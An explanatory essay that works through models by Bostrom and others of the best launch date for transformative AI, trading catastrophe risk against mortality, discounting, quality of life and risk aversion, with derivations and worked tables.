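# How a person and a society may rank the arrival date of transformative AI

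## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change mortality, living standards and the survival of humanity. Writers also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Many of them expect it to bring medicine that could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, but also see some chance that it kills everyone. If safety research lowers that chance over time, people with different stakes will rank the possible arrival dates differently. An old person has a reason to prefer an early launch, since they may die before a later, safer one, while someone who cares about people not yet born has far less reason to hurry. This disagreement predates the 2026 calls to slow AI development, which have made it more pressing.

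*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic Agents*, a short post by Brad West on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023, gives a numerical example of how selfish and altruistic people may rank arrival dates differently. Suppose that transformative AI could arrive today with a 50% chance of human extinction, or in 70 years with a 1% chance. If humanity survives, the AI probably cures ageing and makes life far better. A 55-year-old who thinks only of themselves may prefer the AI to arrive today, because they would rather take an even chance of death or millennia of bliss than live another 15 to 50 years of ordinary life. West argues that someone who gives weight to all future generations would find this choice abhorrent, because it risks quadrillions upon quadrillions of future lives to benefit the relatively few people whom the earlier date would save.

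The upper end of the 15-to-50-year range is optimistic. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the average remaining life of a 55-year-old American as 27.7 years. At 2024 death rates, about 85% of people who reach 55 also reach 70, and about 2% reach 100. A person now 55 is very unlikely to see a launch 70 years away, when they would be 125. For this person, the later date amounts to no launch, and its 1% risk hardly matters.

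A newborn's selfish interest, by contrast, favors the later launch. At the same death rates, 78% of newborns reach the age of 70, so a newborn has about a 77% chance of living through the later launch, compared with 50% for a launch today. The labels "selfish" and "altruistic" in West's post therefore match "early" and "late" less closely than the example suggests.

### What is on the list, and who ranks it

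The options to be ranked are launch dates. A launch is the single moment at which someone deploys transformative AI. Each date has a catastrophe probability (p), which is the chance that the launch kills everyone alive, and losses from waiting. These losses include the deaths from ordinary causes before the launch, the years that everyone else spends in present conditions instead of better ones, and the chance that something else wipes out humanity first.

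Three assessors can rank such a list. The first is a single person who considers only their own remaining life. The second speaks for everyone now alive, from newborns to centenarians, and must somehow combine the interests of people who would benefit from different dates. The third is a society that also counts the people who may live later. A selfless person can still agree with the second assessor. For example, a doctor who wants to save as many of today's patients as possible is not an egoist, but her concern may not extend to people who have not yet been conceived.

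These rankings concern people's interests, which can differ from what they say they want. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper that calculates launch dates for people now alive, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that an old person with a beloved grandchild may favour a later date than the one that best serves their own prospects. People also disagree about the facts, such as how dangerous a launch would be. Olle Häggström was 58 when he replied to the paper on his Substack, close in age to the person in the coin-flip example, but he rejects the gamble. He finds the case for speeding up AI abhorrent, and he also worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65.

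### The working concepts

A hazard is a chance per unit of time. The mortality hazard (m) is a person's chance per year of dying from ordinary causes. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, based on US death rates for 2023, gives a man of 55 a 0.75% chance of dying within a year and a woman of 55 a 0.45% chance. At 80, the chances are 5.6% and 4.1%. Simple models often use a constant hazard because the average remaining life is then one divided by the hazard. At 2.5% a year, a person lives another 40 years on average.

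Humanity as a whole faces an extinction hazard (M), the chance per year that it ends from causes other than the launch. Nobody knows this number. If it were 0.1%, humanity would have a nearly 7% chance of going extinct during a 70-year wait. Waiting therefore carries a risk for future generations too, but in the coin-flip example that risk is small compared with the risk of launching today. Humanity would have about a 92% chance of surviving both the wait and the later launch, against 50% if the launch came today.

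An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a successful launch gives the 55-year-old another 1,400 years on average, the figure Bostrom uses, then a launch today at 50% risk is worth 700 expected years, compared with 27.7 for no launch. The launch would have the higher expected value even if success gave only 56 years. This leaves open whether a sensible person should go by expected years, because the average doesn't show the 50% chance of dying at once.

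Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later. At a rate of 3% a year, a year of life 30 years from now counts for about 41% as much as a year lived now, and one a century from now for about 5%. A person may also care less about distant years because they will probably be dead by then, but the mortality hazard already covers that reason, so including it in the discount rate too would count it twice.

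Health economists use the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which is a year of life multiplied by a weight for how good it is. Full health usually has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0, so ten years with an illness that has a weight of 0.7 equal seven QALYs. In the timing models, the same kind of weight can represent the hope that life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer. If a year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, it gets twice the weight.

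Ranking outcomes for many people rather than one requires a social welfare function, a rule that combines individual welfare levels into a single ranking. Suppose two people have welfare levels of 80 and 20 under policy A, and 50 and 45 under policy B. A rule that adds the levels ranks A higher, by 100 to 95. A rule that adds their square roots ranks B higher, by about 13.8 to 13.4, because the same gain raises the square root of a small number more than that of a large one. The square-root rule is one form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Economists often imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who picks whichever option such a function ranks highest. Which function the planner should use is an ethical choice that the welfare levels don't settle, and it can change which launch date ranks highest.

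The remaining choice is whose welfare to include in the function. A person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts the welfare of people who may exist later. For example, a policy might shorten the lives of ten living people by one year each and bring into existence a hundred people who each live 50 good years. This is a loss of ten years of life on the person-affecting view, but a net gain of 4,990 on an impersonal view that adds up everyone's years.

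Philosophers also apply the term "person-affecting" to milder views that count people who will be born whatever we do. The narrow version is easier to calculate with, but it gives strange results over long waits. It excludes a child born next year, and after a 70-year wait most of the people alive at the launch would have been born too late to count. The impersonal view is awkward in a different way, because possible future people are so numerous that their interests can outweigh those of everyone now alive. Bostrom argued in 2003 that on this view even very long delays can be worth accepting if they lower the risk of extinction.

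### What the models leave out

To keep the calculations manageable, the models assume that there is one launch date, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that success would lower mortality enormously.

The single date is probably the least realistic of these. Bostrom accepts that the technology may arrive through a long series of small advances and deployments as the economy absorbs it, with no specific moment of launch. Developers could widen access to a system in steps and test it at each one. Medical benefits would take longer, since new treatments normally go through extensive clinical trials and then need years to reach patients around the world. Arias and colleagues estimate that an 85-year-old American will live 6.7 more years on average, so even after a successful launch, cures could come too late for people that age.

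Bostrom thinks that the main considerations carry over from one sudden launch to a gradual process. This seems right for the basic trade-off between safety and lost time, but it is less clear when some of the benefits or dangers arrive separately from the launch. Waiting would do less harm if specialised AI cut deaths from disease before anyone deployed the riskier systems, and more if weaker AI put new biological weapons within many people's reach. Bostrom discusses both possibilities and considers the spread of weapons more likely in the short run. The models also assume that an assessor can set the date, although no one has full control over it.

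The assumption that a catastrophe kills everyone matters more for some assessors than for others. Bostrom notes that a badly aligned AI might leave many people alive, and that one could instead read p as the share of humanity expected to die. One person's own chance of death is 50% whether a launch has a 50% chance of killing everybody or is certain to kill a random half of the population. For someone who counts future generations, the difference is vast, because in the second case the survivors can have descendants. The assumption also leaves out outcomes worse than extinction. West observes that a real risk of a world full of immense suffering could deter even a selfish person from the gamble, but a model in which failure simply means death does not include that risk.

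Bostrom assumes that a person's chance of dying each year is one in 40 before the launch and one in 1,400 after a successful one. The first figure is a rough average for the world population. The second is the death rate of healthy young adults in rich countries, which he assumes would stay constant for life. It matches the table by Arias and colleagues, in which a 20-year-old American has a 0.071% chance of dying within the year. He calls the assumption conservative because advanced AI might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people. That is fair if the medicine works as hoped. But the figure depends on treatments that do not exist, and a reader who doubts them should use a number smaller than 1,400.

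### One numerical case for all three assessors

The assessors can only disagree in an instructive way if they look at the same list of dates. In the shared case the catastrophe probability is 50% for a launch today and falls by 10% of its current value with each year of waiting. This is a proportional fall: after one year the risk is 45%, after two years 40.5%. (A fall of ten percentage points a year would bring it to zero in five years.) For a launch after t years,

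p(t) = 0.5 × 0.9^t

The same curve can be written as p(t) = 0.5 × e^(−rt), where r is the rate of safety progress, which is about 0.105 a year here. Bostrom's basic timing model has this form, and 50% is one of the starting risks he tries.

| Years until launch | Catastrophe probability | Percentage points gained by waiting one more year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 29.5% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 17.4% | 1.7 |
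| 20 | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| 30 | 2.1% | 0.2 |
| 70 | 0.03% | less than 0.01 |

Neither number is a forecast. Nobody has measured how fast waiting makes transformative AI safer, and the real rate need not be steady or even positive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends, in an introductory note to its forum version, "not fixating too much on all the specific numbers". The case is useful because it lets us change one assumption at a time. It is also more optimistic than the coin-flip example, where the risk takes 70 years to fall from 50% to 1%, a decline of about 5.4% a year. Here the risk reaches 1% after about 37 years.

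The last column of the table shows why waiting eventually stops being worthwhile for anyone who loses something with each year of delay. Each additional year adds less safety than the one before, but the yearly chance of dying does not fall, and for an ageing person it rises. An assessor's preferred delay is the wait with the highest expected value for that assessor, and the stopping risk is the catastrophe probability at which further waiting is no longer worthwhile.

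Launching today, with a 50% chance of survival, looked attractive to the selfish 55-year-old because the only alternative was a date too late for them to live to see. With more dates to choose from, waiting can be better. A man of that age who waits one year has a 0.75% chance of dying first, but his chance of surviving the launch rises from 50% to 55%. His overall chance of reaching the world after a successful launch is then about 54.6%, compared with 50% if the launch happens today.

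## Calculating one person's preferred date

The 55-year-old man does better by waiting one year than by launching today, but a longer wait may be better still. Bostrom's model calculates the best date for a person with roughly average prospects. Its simplest version has only two options, launching transformative AI today or never launching it.

### Now or never

Without a launch, the person in the model lives another 40 years on average. Bostrom gets this number by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, which is roughly 73, and rounding the result. After a successful launch, the person lives another 1,400 years on average. A launch that has a probability p of killing everyone at once is therefore worth (1 − p) × 1,400 expected years. That is more than 40 years as long as

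p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

At a 97% risk, the launch gives the person 42 expected years, slightly more than they have without it. At 98%, it gives them 28.

The figure of 1,400 years corresponds to a constant death rate of about 0.07% a year, within the 0.05% to 0.08% range that Bostrom gives for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries. The lower end of that range would give 2,000 years, and the upper end 1,250. Individual lifespans would vary widely. At a constant death rate of one in 1,400 a year, about 7% of people would die within a century and half within 970 years.

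When a reader of the forum version objected that 1,400 years looked arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked the figure "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy rises even when the risk is quite high. The break-even risk is not very sensitive to this figure, and with 400 years it is still 90%. It drops a long way only when success adds few years. If success added just 20, perhaps because ageing remained untreatable, the person would have 60 years instead of 40, and the break-even risk would be 33.3%.

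The 97% comes from comparing a launch only with never launching, so it doesn't show whether a later launch would be better. A launch at 96% risk raises the person's average remaining life from 40 years to 56, but it also gives them a 96% chance of dying that day. Bostrom told another forum reader that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, because this version of the model leaves out many important factors. Yet he titled his own table of these results "Acceptable AI-risk", which is partly why readers may make too much of the 97%.

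Bostrom also states the general conclusion more strongly in one copy of the paper than in the other. In the PDF on his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the forum version, it "becomes plausible". Both copies are labelled "version 1.0", and neither explains the difference. "Plausible" is the better word, because the arithmetic, though certain, relies on uncertain inputs. In both copies, Bostrom also claims that the conclusion holds on highly pessimistic assumptions about misaligned AI. This is true only up to a point, because in his own table the best choice for someone who puts the risk at 99% and expects no progress on safety is never to launch.

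### Expected life-years for each launch date

When the risk falls over time, the person can compare today's launch with later ones. The model then needs four inputs: the mortality hazards before and after a successful launch, m0 = 1/40 and m1 = 1/1,400, the starting catastrophe probability p0, and the rate of safety progress r. In the shared case p0 is 50% and r is about 0.105. For a launch after t years, the person's expected remaining years of life are

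E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) × 1/m1

The part before the plus sign is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. For a launch ten years from now, it is 8.8 rather than 10 because the person may die before then.

The part after the plus sign is the number of years they can expect to live after the launch. It is the product of the chance of being alive at the launch (77.9% after ten years), the chance that the launch does not kill everyone (82.6%), and the 1,400 years that follow if both happen. This comes to about 900 years, so a launch in ten years is worth about 909 years altogether.

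| Years until launch | Chance of being alive at the launch | Catastrophe probability | Chance of surviving both the wait and the launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 | 88.2% | 29.5% | 62.2% | 875 |
| 9.4 | 79.1% | 18.6% | 64.4% | 910 |
| 15 | 68.7% | 10.3% | 61.7% | 876 |
| 20 | 60.7% | 6.1% | 57.0% | 813 |
| 30 | 47.2% | 2.1% | 46.2% | 668 |
| 70 | 17.4% | 0.03% | 17.4% | 276 |
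| Never | – | – | – | 40 |

The best date is a little over nine years away. A person who chooses it has a 21% chance of dying before the launch and a 15% chance of dying in it. Waiting 30 years makes the launch far safer but gives a lower total than launching today at 50% risk, because the person will probably be dead by then.

The top of the curve is quite flat. Any launch between about year 7 and year 12 gives a value within 1% of the maximum, so the decimal in 9.4 means very little. This person loses much less by missing the best date by several years than by launching today or waiting for near-perfect safety.

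### Deriving the preferred delay

The formula for the preferred delay comes from asking what happens to E(t) if the launch moves back slightly. In calculus this is the derivative of E(t), which is

E′(t) = e^(−m0·t) × [1 − m0·(1 − p(t))/m1 + r·p(t)/m1]

The bracket is the net gain per year of further delay for someone still alive at time t. The 1 is the extra year of ordinary life before the launch. The term with the minus sign is the expected loss from dying during the additional wait and so missing the long life that a successful launch would have brought. The last term is the expected gain from a safer launch.

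In the shared case, the balance today is 1 − 17.5 + 73.8, so the person gains about 57 expected years per year of delay. After 20 years, the balance is 1 − 32.9 + 9.0, so the person loses about 23 expected years per year of further delay, because there is little danger left to remove.

At the best date the gains and losses cancel, which means that the bracket equals zero. Multiplying it by m1 and collecting the terms that contain p(t) gives

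p(t) × (m0 + r) = m0 − m1

The stopping risk is therefore (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). With the numbers of the shared case, this is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. To find the date, set p0·e^(−r·t) equal to the stopping risk and solve for t:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0·(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)] ≈ 9.4 years

If today's risk is already below the stopping risk, the logarithm is negative and the best date is today.

The starting risk p0 affects the delay but not the stopping risk. If the risk today were 80% instead of 50%, the same person would still stop waiting when it fell to 18.6%, but that would take 13.8 years. From a starting risk of 20%, it would take about eight months. Two people who disagree about how dangerous a launch would be today can therefore agree on how safe it has to become, if they face the same mortality and expect the same rate of progress.

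### The stopping rule for a very large prize

The prize in this calculation is the life that follows a successful launch. If it lasted a million years instead of 1,400, m1 would be almost zero and would drop out of the formula. The few ordinary years before the launch would also hardly count by comparison. Writing m for the hazard during the wait, we get a much simpler rule:

stopping risk = m/(m + r)

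We can derive the same rule without counting years at all. If the prize is large enough, the only thing that matters is the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, which is e^(−m·t) × (1 − p(t)). A short further wait reduces this chance in proportion to m(1 − p), because the person may die before a launch that would have gone well. It raises the chance in proportion to r·p, because the launch becomes safer. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal:

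m(1 − p) = r·p

Rearranging this gives p = m/(m + r). Waiting is therefore better as long as the odds of catastrophe, p/(1 − p), are higher than m/r. In the shared case m/r is about 0.24, so the person should stop waiting once a catastrophe is about a quarter as likely as a success.

In the shared case, the rule gives a stopping risk of 19.2% and a delay of 9.1 years, compared with 18.6% and 9.4 years for a prize of 1,400 years. Making the prize practically infinite brings the preferred launch forward by only about three months. Even an almost infinite reward is no reason to accept a 50% risk today if a safer launch is coming and the person will probably live to see it, because the reward is available on every date.

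That is also why the same person can have a break-even risk of 97% and a stopping risk of 19%. They would accept a 97% risk only if no safer date would ever come. The exact formula for the stopping risk gives both figures. If r is zero, so that waiting adds no safety, the formula becomes (m0 − m1)/m0, which is 97.1%.

The derivation works for any constant yearly chance m of losing the prize while waiting, not just an average person's mortality. An older person, or someone concerned with the survival of humanity, can use the same rule with a different value of m.

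### Why fast and slow safety progress both favour an early launch

The rate of safety progress appears twice in the formula for the delay, with opposite effects. Faster progress lowers the stopping risk, so the person waits for a safer launch, but it also brings the risk down to that level sooner. The results below are for an initial risk of 50% and unchanged mortality figures.

| Yearly fall in the catastrophe probability | Stopping risk | Preferred delay |
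|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 3% | 44% | 4.4 years |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 7.5% | 24% | 9.6 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

If the risk falls by 1% a year, it drops only from 50% to 49.5% in the first year. That is too little to make up for a 2.5% chance of dying, so the person is better off launching at once. Waiting becomes better than launching at once when the risk falls by more than about 2.3% a year. At 90% a year, waiting is extremely valuable, but only for a short time, because the risk is down to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two.

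Intermediate rates of progress give the longest waits, and the shared case is close to the maximum. With a 50% starting risk and these mortality figures, no steady rate of progress can justify a delay of more than about 9.6 years. A reader who finds 10% a year too optimistic and uses 3% instead should therefore expect an earlier preferred date, even though the launch would be much more dangerous.

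Longer waits require a higher starting risk. If the risk is 99% today and falls by 1% a year, the preferred delay is 35.5 years. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, the delay is 58.1 years. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the delay is about 31.4 years. The table in the forum version mistakenly lists 14.3 years. A reader who recalculated the table pointed out the error, and the formula confirms the corrected figure.

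### How likely is the medicine?

All of this assumes that a successful launch gives the person a very long life. The case for this rests on the discoveries people expect a much more capable intelligence to make. Bostrom describes cancer therapies that eliminate every tumour without side effects, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease that regrows lost neurons. In support, he cites a 1999 book on medical nanotechnology, his own 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. According to Häggström, the essay's central idea is that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade.

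These arguments concern what is possible and offer little basis for a date. Some people who reject Bostrom's conclusion still accept this part of the argument. Häggström writes that the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent" if someone builds an aligned superintelligence. His objections concern what people want and whether they have consented to the gamble.

The model can account for doubt that a launch would extend this person's life so much. Let s be the chance that a launch without a catastrophe gives them the 1,400 years, and suppose that otherwise they live another 40 years, as they would have without the launch. They then live s × 1,400 + (1 − s) × 40 years on average after such a launch, and this average replaces 1/m1 in the formulas.

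| What a launch without a catastrophe brings | Average years after the launch | Break-even risk, now or never | Stopping risk | Preferred delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years for certain | 1,400 | 97.1% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 50% chance of 1,400 years | 720 | 94.4% | 18.1% | 9.6 years |
| 10% chance of 1,400 years | 176 | 77.3% | 14.8% | 11.5 years |
| 20 extra years for certain | 60 | 33.3% | 6.4% | 19.5 years |
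| 1% chance of 1,400 years | 54 | 25.4% | 4.9% | 22.1 years |
| No extra years | 40 | 0% | 0% | Never launch |

Moderate doubt hardly changes the preferred date. Someone who gives the medicine an even chance of working would wait about three months longer than someone who is sure it will work. The result changes substantially only for someone who puts the chance well below 10% or expects a gain of a few decades at most.

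The calculation assumes that s is the same for every launch date. If a longer wait also made the medicine more likely to work, or made this person more likely to get it, the preferred delay would be longer.

Another reason for doubt is that a treatment may exist without reaching the person who needs it. One forum reader listed several ways this could happen, including unequal access, capture by elites and the exclusion of whole countries, and suggested that perhaps only some 3,000 billionaires would live for 1,400 years. In that case, the average remaining life of eight billion people would rise by less than five hours. For almost everyone s would be zero, and on these assumptions a launch with any risk would shorten their expected lives. The scenario is extreme, but anyone who uses the 1,400 years to calculate their own preferred date assumes that they will receive the treatment.

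The medicine could also arrive years after a successful launch, because a trial may have to observe patients for ten years unless better methods can predict the outcome. Suppose that the person's mortality does not fall until ten years after the launch. They then have a 22% chance of dying in the meantime, and the value of life after the launch falls from 1,400 years to about 1,100. But the preferred delay stays at about 9.4 years, because the ten-year lag is the same whatever the launch date. This holds only if the person's yearly chance of dying stays constant rather than rising with age.

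Some people may not want a much longer life. Häggström thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most would find the question absurd rather than name even 1%. A forum commenter similarly observed that societies give extreme longevity no priority, and asked what the model implies for someone who assigns it no value. The last row of the table shows that if years beyond the normal lifespan count for nothing, and life after the launch is no better than life now, there is no reason to take any risk.

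Even a launch that killed nobody could have a negative value. Another commenter argued that an AI controlled by a few powerful people might leave everyone else alive but in inescapable servitude. Very long lives would make this worse. If a year of servitude were ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good, and the servitude lasted as long as the hoped-for life, then about a 9% chance of it would cancel the expected benefit of such a launch.

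### Longer lives without a launch

Life extension may not depend on transformative AI. If specialised AI or ordinary medical research produced treatments for ageing first, a person would lose less by waiting for transformative AI.

Bostrom gives the example of a society that becomes confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. A launch 50 years from now might then make sense. If mortality fell in the same proportion, people would face five years of ordinary mortality and 45 years at a tenth of it, for the same total risk of death as 9.5 years at today's rate. The effect is just as large in the shared case, where cutting mortality before the launch to a tenth of its present level from the start would lower the stopping risk from 18.6% to 1.7% and raise the preferred delay from 9.4 years to about 32.

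Cryonics, the preservation of dead people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, would also reduce what a person loses by waiting. In the forum discussion, Bostrom said there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing technology already preserves people well enough, although almost nobody uses it. Someone who has arranged to be preserved, and who thinks a successful launch would give them an even chance of revival, would lose only half as much as others by dying before the launch. With a very large prize, their preferred delay in the shared case would be about 17 years instead of 9.

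Bostrom treats an early breakthrough against ageing as a possibility to explore, and considers it more plausible if transformative AI is still several decades away. One forum reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely it is, although he admits that it could push the best launch date back considerably. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far and that expensive treatments would struggle to reach enough people, but he did not give a number. The complaint seems fair, because a person who expects effective treatments for ageing within a decade or two has a selfish reason to wait much longer than 9.4 years, and how much longer depends on a probability that the model does not include.

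## Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

The 9.4-year delay depends partly on assumptions about what the person wants. The calculation assumes that a year of life in the 27th century matters as much as next year, that life after the launch is no better than life now, and that a 50% chance of 1,400 years is worth as much as 700 years for certain. Many people would reject at least one of these assumptions.

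### Impatience and the chance of dying

Bostrom's discount rate covers only pure time preference and excludes the chance of dying. Some economists instead derive discounting from mortality. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models people who have no other reason to be impatient. A selfish person's discount rate is then roughly their yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes plus the yearly chance of human extinction. Either method works on its own, but combining them counts the chance of death twice.

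Suppose a person with no pure time preference adds 2.5% a year to the discount rate because they might not live to enjoy the later years. This counts the risk of dying before the launch twice. It also applies the old death rate to the years after the launch, when the medicine is supposed to have removed most of that risk. The 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of 39, and the preferred delay rises from 9.4 to 11.0 years, although neither the person's prospects nor their wishes have changed.

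Real pure time preference enters the formula as a rate ρ, added to both mortality hazards:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−(m0+ρ)·t))/(m0+ρ) + e^(−(m0+ρ)·t) × (1 − p(t)) × 1/(m1+ρ)

The preferred delay becomes

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0·(m0 + ρ + r)/(m0 − m1)]

At 3% a year, the stopping risk in the shared case falls from 18.6% to 15.1%, and the preferred delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

The delay rises because discounting removes most of the long life's value. At a 3% discount rate, an average of 1,400 further years is worth 32.6 years at today's value, while the 40 years of ordinary life are worth 18.2. The long life is then 1.8 times as valuable as the ordinary one, compared with 35 times without discounting. If the only alternative is never to launch, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97.1% to 44.2%.

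A launch today at 50% risk is therefore worth 16.3 discounted years, less than the 18.2 from never launching. Waiting 11.3 years gives 23.2. Even a 30-year wait gives 20.8, although it was worse than launching today when all years counted equally. The exact date still matters little, since a person who discounts at 3% but launches after 9.4 years loses less than half a percent of the maximum.

Discounting also makes the 1,400-year figure less important. If life after the launch lasted a million years on average, its discounted value would rise only from 32.6 to 33.3 years.

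When safety progress is slow, the same 3% discount rate has a much larger effect. If the catastrophe probability starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, a person who doesn't discount should launch at once, while one who discounts at 3% should wait 29 years. If it falls by 0.1% a year, the wait is 142 years, by which time the person has about a 3% chance of being alive. For the person who discounts, launching is better than never launching only if the risk is below 44.2%, so at 50% they lose little by waiting. The maximum delay of 9.6 years for a 50% starting risk therefore applies only to people who don't discount.

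### A better life as well as a longer one

In Bostrom's formula, a year before the launch has a quality weight of q0 and a year after it has a weight of q1. The stopping risk is then

(m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r) × [1 − (q0/q1) × (m1 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ)]

Without discounting, doubling the quality of life after the launch shortens the preferred delay only from 9.4 to 9.2 years, because the 1,400 years after the launch were already worth far more than the few years before it.

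With a 3% discount rate, the same doubling in quality of life raises the stopping risk from 15.1% to 24.7% and cuts the delay from 11.3 to 6.7 years. Discounting therefore lengthens the preferred delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years for someone who expects life after the launch to be no better, but shortens it from 9.2 to 6.7 years for an otherwise identical person who expects life to become twice as good.

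Impatience has this double effect because it lowers the value of the distant centuries, which makes risking one's present life for them less attractive, but it also makes postponing an improvement worse. If life after the launch is no better year by year, there is no improvement to postpone, and only the first effect remains. If life is much better, the second effect is stronger.

Rearranging the formula shows that the stopping risk is a weighted average of the stopping risk without discounting, with weight m0 + r, and 1 − q0/q1, with weight ρ. The second number is the highest risk that someone would take if they were so impatient that they cared only about how good life is right now. They would accept no risk for a life of equal quality, and up to 50% for one twice as good. A higher discount rate moves the stopping risk towards this number, down towards 0% in the first case and up towards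 50% in the second.

The effect of the discount rate on the preferred delay changes direction when q1/q0 = 1 + (m0 − m1)/r, which is about 1.23 in the shared case. At that ratio, the preferred delay is 9.3 years at any discount rate.

| Quality of life after the launch compared with now | No discounting | 1.5% a year | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
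| 1.23 times as good | 9.3 years | 9.3 years | 9.3 years | 9.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 6.0 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Better without limit | 9.1 years | 5.7 years | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |

The ratio of 1.23 applies only when the risk falls by 10% a year. If it falls by 1% a year, life has to become about 3.4 times as good before greater impatience makes an earlier launch preferable. In one example from Bostrom's tables, the starting risk is 80%, the risk falls by 1% a year and life is twice as good after the launch. The preferred delay then rises from 21.9 years at a 1.5% discount rate to 31.4 years at 5%. Bostrom is right that discounting speeds up the launch when the quality gap is "sufficiently large", but the size required depends on how quickly waiting improves safety.

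Further increases in q1 soon make little difference to the stopping risk, because the part of the formula in square brackets approaches 1 and the risk approaches (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r). This is the rule for a very large prize, m/(m + r), with impatience added to mortality. With ρ at 3%, the limit is 34.3%. Even a person who expects boundless happiness should therefore wait about 3.6 years in the shared case, since the same happiness would follow a safer launch.

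"Twice as good" is harder to define. On the usual health scale, full health has a weight of 1, so a cure can double the quality of life only for someone whose present weight is 0.5 or less. Reaching the turning point of 1.23 requires only a rise from 0.81 to full health. For someone already healthy, any improvement has to come from things the scale does not measure, such as greater wealth or new abilities, and a ratio of two or ten is a guess about how much these would matter.

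### How impatient people are in experiments

Bostrom calls 3% a medium discount rate and also tries 1.5% and 5%. Experiments suggest that many people are far more impatient. *Individual discount rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021), a meta-analysis of laboratory and field experiments, found a mean rate of 33% a year after correcting for publication bias. It also found signs that results that seemed unintuitive were less likely to be published. An earlier version of the paper estimated that this bias had doubled the mean reported rate.

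Growiec and Prettner write that macroeconomic models usually use a discount rate of around 5%, and that such rates should be consistent with interest rates and capital accumulation across the economy. They take the gap as a sign that individual preferences do not simply add up to those of a population.

| Yearly discount rate | Preferred delay if life is no better | Preferred delay if life is twice as good |
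|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 33% | 21.3 years | 1.8 years |

At a 33% discount rate, a year of life ten years from now counts for about 4% as much as a year lived now. The 1,400 years are worth 3.0 discounted years and the ordinary 40 are worth 2.8, so longevity alone gives the person almost no reason to take a risk. They would wait until the probability of catastrophe had fallen to 5.3%. But if they expect life to become more than about 2.65 times as good, they should launch today at a 50% risk of catastrophe. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the quality ratio, the least well measured number in the model.

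There are reasons not to put 33% straight into the formula. Matousek and colleagues report that results vary widely, and that they differ between laboratory and field experiments and between students and other participants. People tend to be less patient about health than about money, which suggests a rate above the mean for life-years, but they are more patient when a choice is framed negatively. A launch involves both a gain in health and a chance of death, so it is unclear which finding should carry more weight.

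Measured discount rates can also include people's awareness that they may die before a later reward arrives, so adding such a rate to the mortality hazard would again count death twice. But the overlap is small, since a mortality hazard of 2.5% explains little of a 33% rate.

The formula also assumes that impatience stays constant for centuries. Growiec and Prettner note that a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, probably describes people better. Someone may strongly prefer this year to next year but barely prefer 2090 to 2091, so a rate measured over a short wait is a poor guide to how much they value distant years. Such a person may also fail to keep to their own plan. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. They could choose a launch date ten years ahead, find the immediate danger too frightening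 when the day comes, and keep postponing the launch.

### When extra years are worth less

A person can have no pure time preference and still think that going from 30 to 40 years of life matters more than going from 1,390 to 1,400. This makes them averse to gambling with their lifespan. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, even though it would leave their expected lifespan unchanged.

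He models this preference with a function that economists call constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here x is the person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years, and γ measures their aversion to risk. If γ is zero, value rises in proportion to x. If γ is 0.26, doubling x always multiplies its value by about 1.67, whether it goes from 10 to 20 or from 700 to 1,400. The best launch date is then the one that maximises

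p(t) × u(years before the launch) + (1 − p(t)) × u(years before and after the launch)

Health economists usually write the function as x^α, and γ is 1 − α. Bostrom reports that estimates of α typically lie between 0.65 and 0.85. This range gives his high and low values for γ, 0.35 and 0.15, and his middle value, 0.26, corresponds to an α of 0.74. The blog Healthcare Economist reports a similar figure for α, about 0.75, from the health economist Han Bleichrodt.

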